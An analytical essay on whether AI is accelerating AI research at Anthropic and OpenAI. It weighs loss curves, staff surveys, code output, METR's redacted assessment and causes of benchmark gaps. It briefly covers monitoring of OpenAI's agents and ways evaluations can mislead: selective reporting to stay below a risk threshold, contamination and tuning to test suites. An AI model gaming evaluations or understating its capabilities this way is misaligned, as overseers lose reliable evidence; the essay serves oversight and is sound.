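In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's sudden improvement made up for lost time. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model nicknamed Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, then used the computing power that had built up to train larger models.

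The timing is plausible. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates for the largest training runs are usually three to four months. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but a new improvement starting with GPT-5.3.

The fall from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year. The rate since February is almost four times that. But if OpenAI's problems only delayed improvements that would otherwise have arrived evenly, the underlying rate could have been 0.04 a year all along.

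If this explanation is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months at a rate of 0.156 a year, or in one and a half to two years at 0.04 a year. If OpenAI keeps publishing its losses on the same test, outsiders should be able to tell during 2027 which rate is closer. A continued rapid fall would be evidence that catching up is not the full explanation, but it would not show that AI was responsible.

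Anthropic's data give the catching-up explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. So the sevenfold ratio is partly due to OpenAI's slow improvement before 2026.

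Each company tested its models on its own code, so only the rates of change of the two curves can be compared, not their levels. The same is true of the capability indices.

### Why benchmark scores did not rise seven times as fast

Epoch AI's index shows no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and neither does METR's own capability index. At first sight this looks like a mismatch between a company's private figure and the public evidence. But Kaplan's response includes several pairs of models with similar losses and very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures, with capability on Anthropic's index, the AECI:

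| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the public rate of 14 points a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

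Suppose that pretraining contributes 2 of the 14 points a year and everything else contributes 12. If pretraining's contribution becomes seven times as large, the total rises to 26 points a year. A developer could then truthfully report sevenfold progress in pretraining, although its models would be improving only 1.9 times as fast as before.

Even 26 points a year would probably have shown up in the public data before long. On December 5, METR suggested a further explanation in a research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output, for example by working through a problem over thousands of tokens before answering. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores but hardly affects the loss, which measures one prediction at a time. METR thinks the balance between this kind of improvement and improvement in the loss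 has varied among OpenAI's models.

If OpenAI gained mostly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, the index could rise steadily throughout. In the invented example, pretraining's contribution might have risen from 2 points to 12 while reasoning's fell from 12 to 2. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, and the published losses are not enough to test it because they do not show how much each model gained from reasoning.

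The conversion rate between the two scales may not be constant either. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.022 a year would add about 8 points a year, reasonably close to the 6 points Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models. But a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points, and no public index has risen nearly that fast. Two models are too few to establish a conversion rate, so this comparison is mainly a reason not to convert the recent fall in loss into index points.

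Kaplan also doubts that loss would work well as a limit on AI development. Developers can change the loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit on pretraining could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The adjustments matter even without a limit, because outsiders could not detect them in a private test on private code.

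### Anthropic's staff survey

Pretraining loss measures the model itself, so companies have also asked their staff how much models help with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extra work they took on because AI made it easy.

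Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It cites research by METR, which found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made their work take about 20% less time, but AI had made it take about 20% longer. The same error, a factor of about 1.5, would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to about 2.7. The developers in the trial had much weaker models and less practice with them, so Anthropic's staff may be better judges, but nobody has published a similar trial inside the company.

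Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the estimate is much too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asks how much faster employees would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. He guesses about 1.55 times for Anthropic, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, but has little confidence in the exact figures.

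"Four times as productive" could mean several other things. It could mean that AI helps as much as quadrupling the number of staff, which helps less than making everyone four times as fast, because a larger team has to divide up the work and coordinate. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That figure can be high even when AI helps little, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. For example, a researcher might ask a model for 20 charts but would have drawn only two by hand.

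Greenblatt criticises Anthropic for saying too little about how it asked the question and how seriously it took the answers. He would prefer a careful survey by an outside organisation, focused on employees who understand the different definitions, even if they are not a representative sample. An outsider cannot run such a survey from public data, but it would take the company little effort compared with running new tests.

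### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's code figures are based on merged code, so they do not depend on people's memories. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

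The baseline is not entirely clear, because Anthropic compares 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise, so the two comparisons should give different results.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the code figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day coding and half on other work, and needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could at most double the other work, and so use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other, or that much of the new code has little value.

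Kwa's simplest model lets them replace each other to some extent. It assumes that research output is proportional to

code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

and that AI does not speed up the other work at all. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research. Kwa also tried models in which it was easier or harder to replace one kind of work with the other, and the answer hardly changed. If replacing it is hard, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it is easy, a smaller speedup is enough, because researchers shift their time towards coding.

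This estimate holds only if the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With the middle estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise would amount to about 4.4 times as much useful code and 2.1 times as much research. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, thought the discount should be larger. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7 times, and the same formula gives 1.6 times as much research, close to Greenblatt's guess.

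Anthropic gives an example of additional work that would be hard to value. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says that staff would not otherwise have done work of this kind. Counting it as four years of productivity would exaggerate its value to the company, because Anthropic had not considered it worth four years of an engineer's time.

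On the other hand, Kwa's model may be too pessimistic in assuming that AI helps only with code. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice and taken a detour, and had different models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. These results are weak evidence that Claude could speed up research decisions overall, because a researcher would need to know when to follow its suggestions.

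Kwa's central estimate for researchers is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. He expects a smaller effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI has published a measure of how much work it delegates to AI. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The ratio had risen quickly, since the agents' total effort was still below the human staff's in June 2026.

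This does not mean that OpenAI's researchers do 4.1 times as much research, because an agent-workday measures effort, including effort on failed attempts. Running three agents at once is also more like hiring three assistants than like working three times as fast, and in Greenblatt's terms the extra assistants are worth less than the extra speed. More than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI expected to take a person four to eight hours required at least one intervention. OpenAI also found that its staff rarely used agents for high-level planning.

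Use of agents is very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. If a small group runs most of the agents, the ratio for the whole organisation is a poor measure of how much a typical researcher benefits.

The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August. This is a closer measure of research output, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then. Its report does not separate the effect of computing power from that of AI assistance, and each probably made the other more valuable.

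### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's statements allow a rough consistency check. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the uplift in staff productivity would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe" to double overall progress. If the observed uplift was fourfold, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold.

To estimate the effect of smaller uplifts, we need an assumption about what happens in between. The simplest is a constant elasticity, which means that each 1% increase in uplift always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage:

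progress = uplift^*ε*.

Setting 2 = 40^*ε* gives *ε* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19. At fourfold uplift, progress would then be 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

Greenblatt expects much more progress from the same uplift. He assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to uplift^0.55 when computing power stays the same, that algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which staff productivity does not affect. The formula is

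progress = ⅔ × uplift^0.55 + ⅓.

The table compares the two formulas, starting with Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 and Kwa's basic result of 2.8. It includes 12 to show what would follow if uplift were three times the March survey result.

| Uplift | Progress with constant elasticity of 0.19 | Progress with Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 2.8× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 1.3× | about 1.75× |
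| 12× | 1.6× | 2.9× |

On Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles at an uplift of about 5.3, so a fourfold uplift would put Anthropic close to its threshold. On Anthropic's figures, even a twelvefold uplift would leave it well short. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, but even with 0.3, doubling would take an uplift of about 21, roughly half the 40 that Anthropic's statement implies. Anthropic must therefore either believe that research depends very heavily on things other than labour or mean something different by "uplift". Greenblatt suspects that the survey figure may not correspond to any precise definition, in which case the 40 would not be meaningful either.

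The phrase "order of magnitude" is vague, but this makes only a modest difference to the result. Fourfold uplift would give 1.4 times the progress if Anthropic meant five times the observed uplift, and about 1.25 times if it meant 20 times.

The assumption of constant elasticity probably matters more. A company with plenty of computing power but too few engineers gains a lot from making them faster. As they speed up, they spend more time waiting for experiments to run, and further gains in productivity help less. If progress does double at 40 times the productivity, the first fourfold increase may therefore bring more than the 1.3 times the progress that the formula predicts, and the increase from four to 40 times may bring less than predicted.

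### Comparison with the benchmark trend

If every leading company's progress became 1.3 times as fast, the public index would rise by about 18 points a year instead of 14. After six months, it would be about 2 points above the old trend, or about 4 points above if progress became 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model in early December extends about 6 points above the central forecast, so either acceleration could easily go unnoticed at first. The steady public trend therefore does not contradict Anthropic's survey.

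The change in the public index is larger for Anthropic alone, whose best score rose about twice as fast between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 as it had before. If AI assistance made progress 1.3 times as fast, it would explain about a third of that speedup on a logarithmic scale. If it made progress 1.75 times as fast, as Greenblatt's formula gives for fourfold uplift, it would explain about three-quarters. Both shares are probably too high, because the fourfold estimate was for Mythos Preview, which staff started using only in late February, and they must have done much of the research behind these models with weaker ones.

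nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024 and now covers these later models, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

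Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), thinks that several causes contributed. *dprkay's Shortform* redraws a chart of AECI scores from METR, which has seen some of Anthropic's internal data and argues that there was more than a one-off jump. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before matched the points well. That rate is higher than the 1.3 times from the elasticity calculation, but there are too few models to rule out 1.3.

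As with Google DeepMind's steady index, none of these comparisons shows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and a productivity gain in March may affect only models released many months later. The baseline trend also already includes some of AI's contribution, since by the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic's engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as in the years up to 2024.

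## Assessments by outsiders with inside access

Anthropic has let METR see some of the internal evidence that other outsiders lack. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet automate research in spring 2026, and tried to measure how much faster those models were improving that autumn. METR has also worked inside OpenAI, together with Redwood Research, but it tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and did not measure the pace of OpenAI's research.

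### The missing survey answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed it could.

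Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations. Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

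METR published two versions of its review in May. One assessed the risk report as it stood. The other, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result and left nearly all of METR's other criticisms unchanged.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had put it at 40%, the results would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

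The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and it put the key question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. After its own trial with programmers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

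Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully replace a researcher, and progress could speed up greatly before that point. METR gave the example of a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only set the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic's private material, which included index scores and examples of the model's mistakes, supported the same conclusion, but METR did not consider it sufficient by itself.

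In this case, public evidence supported a company's conclusion better than the company's own evidence did. But evidence from months of public use isn't available for models that a company keeps to itself, and those models matter most for AI R&D.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

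### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering the period up to July 15, on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

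METR also read the private version, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public wording was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that the speedup was 1.97 times by one leading indicator. METR thought calling this roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it below 2.

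The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high partly justifies it. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. Readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97, even by checking public benchmarks, which were compatible with both.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

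### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did that review as part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it received, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

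METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's analysis of the scores but did not repeat the tests. An error like the one in Anthropic's language-model training task, where different machines had different processors, could have carried over into METR's results unless it showed up in the records.

The unreleased models still gave METR an advantage over other outsiders. Anthropic told METR when each of these models became available to most of its staff, so METR could place them on the same timeline as the public ones. This reduces the problem that public trends lag behind internal ones.

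METR took no payment from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. However, one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

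Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

### How much faster Anthropic's models were improving

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

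The main evidence METR could publish was the slope ratio of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, which can change the result noticeably. When the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart without the large Mythos models, the recent rate was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line.

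METR's estimate also depends on how it assumes difficulty is distributed across the tasks. The further an analysis places the hardest tasks above the rest, the more points a model gains by solving a few more of them. Under different assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

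When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One of METR's two possible explanations is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. If the recent rate is about 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. For this explanation to account for the whole fall, the true earlier rate would have to be about 21.

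The other possible explanation is that Anthropic trains its models less towards benchmarks than other developers do. Other companies' high scores could then make the tests look easier than they are, so a Claude model that passed the same tests would be underrated. If this affected recent tests more than old ones, the figure of 1.4 would be too low.

Anthropic may be well short of the threshold of double its earlier rate on the first reading, but close to it on the second. An outsider could look for evidence of the second reading by testing several companies' models on new, unpublished tasks. If Claude models did better than expected from their benchmark scores, and other companies' models did worse, that would favour 1.9.

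METR also warned that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025. A slow earlier period makes a later speedup look larger. On the public index, Anthropic's best score rose 2.1 times as fast between Claude Opus 4.5 and June 2026 as it had before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as the industry's best score.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic had given it the training compute figures, so it could check whether growth had sped up. Compute that keeps growing at the same rate helps sustain the existing rate of progress but does not explain an increase in it.

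That means a single large model could still have caused a jump. dprkay points out that METR may have meant only that Anthropic's computing power was not growing faster over the whole period, in which case Claude Mythos Preview could still have used an unusually large amount. If it did not, Anthropic must have used less computing power for Claude Opus 4.7 than its trend would predict, because the two models came out nine days apart and Mythos Preview was much better.

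METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

If we take METR's figures at face value, an acceleration of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the earlier rate of progress. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With an acceleration of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of a doubling, so whether AI's share is 60% or 80% matters less for the threshold than whether progress has doubled.

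The interviews give some idea of how AI helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers, and two of them mentioned hiring. The sample is small, but hiring is an obvious alternative explanation, since a growing company would do more research even without better tools.

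METR thought AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early "signs of life". So far, AI has mostly helped people do research instead of replacing them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how productive Anthropic's staff would have to be for AI to double its overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

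1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must more than double their rate for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
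3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, further progress takes more work. Cotra therefore puts the necessary uplift today at perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the average of about 12x in METR's informal October poll of Anthropic staff, which METR considered very loose evidence. It is far below the uplift of about 40x that Anthropic's April statements implied, so either Anthropic's earlier reasoning was too cautious or Cotra's assumptions are too generous.

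Cotra's method gives a very different answer for the lower ratio. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, a ratio of 1.4 requires them to improve 1.6 times as fast. Squaring 1.6 gives a productivity multiplier of about 2.6, close to the 2.5 estimated by METR researcher Thomas Kwa. We therefore can't use the productivity estimates to choose between 1.4 and 1.9, because each ratio fits one of them.

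Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic was slightly more cautious in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, where it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. One difficulty with Cotra's conclusion is that METR compared the recent rate with a 19-month average, whereas Anthropic's policy also refers to the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI. For example, if Anthropic once sustained 18 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

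### Reasoning training that arrived late

nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got OpenAI's 2024 speedup from reasoning training a year late is also an objection to METR's 80% figure. The break in late 2025 appears in Anthropic's scores on the public ECI, so nobody needs the AECI or unreleased models to see it.

The comparison with OpenAI makes this argument persuasive. OpenAI's staff also had capable coding agents by late 2025. If those agents had doubled the rate of progress, we might expect OpenAI's scores to have started rising faster a second time, and by nostalgebraist's account they had not. The size of the change also fits the argument, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

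The timing fits this explanation less well. Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break that METR used, so the explanation works only if Anthropic considerably expanded this kind of training later in the year. That is possible, but outsiders could check it only if they knew how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning.

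METR also agrees with nostalgebraist that other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. The two disagree about why the faster pace has lasted. A new training method could raise the rate permanently, or its benefits could run out and AI assistance could then sustain the pace. The index would show the same straight line in either case.

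METR saw evidence that bears on this question, but Anthropic redacted it. One Anthropic researcher told METR which explanation they favoured, but the published version gives it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so outside readers cannot tell whether that factor was reinforcement learning.

### A jump or a faster slope

A second objection is that Mythos Preview caused a one-time jump, after which Anthropic's progress continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible based on public models alone, but that the evidence from unreleased models rules it out. The estimated ratio rose from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models to 1.9 in METR's estimate, which included the newest internal models.

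dprkay's refit, with a jump at Mythos Preview and progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards, combines the two accounts. A better model may take time to affect research, because staff have to learn to use it and new models take time to train. When dprkay moved the change in slope to ten weeks after staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

These lower ratios are consistent with METR's, since both lie inside its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump. If METR's line has to climb from the older models to the Mythos models without one, it will be steeper than a line that starts after the jump. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

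Observing for longer would help to tell the two accounts apart. Anthropic's index would rise 4 points more in a year at a rate of 29 points than at 25, which is roughly 1.63 times an earlier rate of 15. Individual scores have errors of nearly 4 points, so a few more models may still not settle the matter. dprkay also notes that the margins of error are so wide that the apparent acceleration could be noise.

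### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

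Outsiders can check some of the remaining evidence. METR's chart of AECI scores was clear enough for dprkay to fit new lines to it, even though the unreleased models appear only under labels such as "Model 3". But outsiders can't calculate the scores, because most of the underlying tests are private.

The 80% figure is much harder to check. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters for any forecast, but much of the analysis behind it is also redacted, so readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

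METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another competent group might therefore have settled on 50% instead of 80% from the same material. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended them in an X post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding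 up the company's research.

The defence is plausible for details such as which training methods had worked best, because these could help competitors move faster, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, from which a competitor could learn how well Anthropic is doing but not how to copy it. Anthropic's view of what it can safely publish may also change. In December, it published its record of pretraining loss, less than two weeks after OpenAI had published one.

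Anthropic could make METR's judgment easier to trust without publishing anything more by giving a second outside group the same unredacted material and letting that group publish its own estimates of the speedup and of AI's share. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full version.

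## What a mismatch shows

An outsider often has only two figures that don't match, because the developer has withheld or redacted the records that might explain why. Dishonesty is one possible cause, and there are at least seven others.

### Eight causes of a gap

| Cause | Gap it predicts | Further pattern to look for | Test that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different task mix | Either score higher, by a fairly steady amount | Other companies' models show a similar gap | Run several companies' models on both sets and compare tasks of the same type |
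| Harness or elicitation | Usually private score higher, because the developer knows its model best | The gap varies with the kind of task; many attempts end in tool errors or timeouts | Run the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses |
| Different model version | Private score higher if the public gets a weaker version, lower if the developer tested an early one | Scores on unrelated tests shift too | Run one public test on both versions |
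| Contamination of the public test | Public score higher | The model recalls answers or passes faulty tasks | Write new, unpublished tasks of the same kind |
| Tuning to the internal suite | Private score higher, by more with each new model | Gains do not carry over to other internal work | Build new internal tasks from work done after training ended |
| Saturation | Public gains smaller than private gains | Many models have nearly the same public score | Use a harder public test |
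| Selective reporting | Published scores better than the full set, or worse if the developer wants to stay below a threshold | Tests come and go between system cards | Fix the list of tests in advance and publish every result |
| Misreporting | Whichever direction suits the developer | The gap remains when the tasks, harness and version are the same | Let outsiders rerun the test or inspect its logs |

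The direction of a gap is weak evidence of its cause, because every cause in the table except contamination can make the developer's figure look better than the public one. Several causes can also act at once and partly cancel each other out.

### Task mix, harness and model version

Researchers at Meta built a benchmark called Harvest from requests that the company's engineers had typed to coding agents. *REAP* (2026) reports that five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Harvest's private tasks. In February 2026, the best score on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, more than 20 points above the best Harvest score.

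Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* reports that 47.7% of Harvest's 132 tasks are in Hack, a programming language that Meta developed, and only 18.9% are in Python, the sole language of SWE-bench Verified. The engineers' requests also assume knowledge of internal vocabulary and earlier changes. A different task mix would produce a similar drop for every company's models, and the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did score within about a point of each other.

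But contamination of SWE-bench Verified would produce the same pattern if all three companies had trained on the same public code. Testing the models on new, unpublished Python tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified would help separate the two explanations. If the models still scored about 80%, the gap would more likely come from Harvest's unusual tasks, whereas a score of about 60% would make contamination the more likely cause.

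A harness's effect can vary by kind of task, so its average effect may be misleading. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, once in Anthropic's own harness and once in a neutral one that works with any company's models. Overall, the model scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. But in Anthropic's harness it did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points better on the 19 from programming contests. Switching harnesses therefore changed the gap between the two kinds of task by about 33 points. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it. With GPT-5.5, overall scores in OpenAI's harness and the neutral one were also within about a point of each other.

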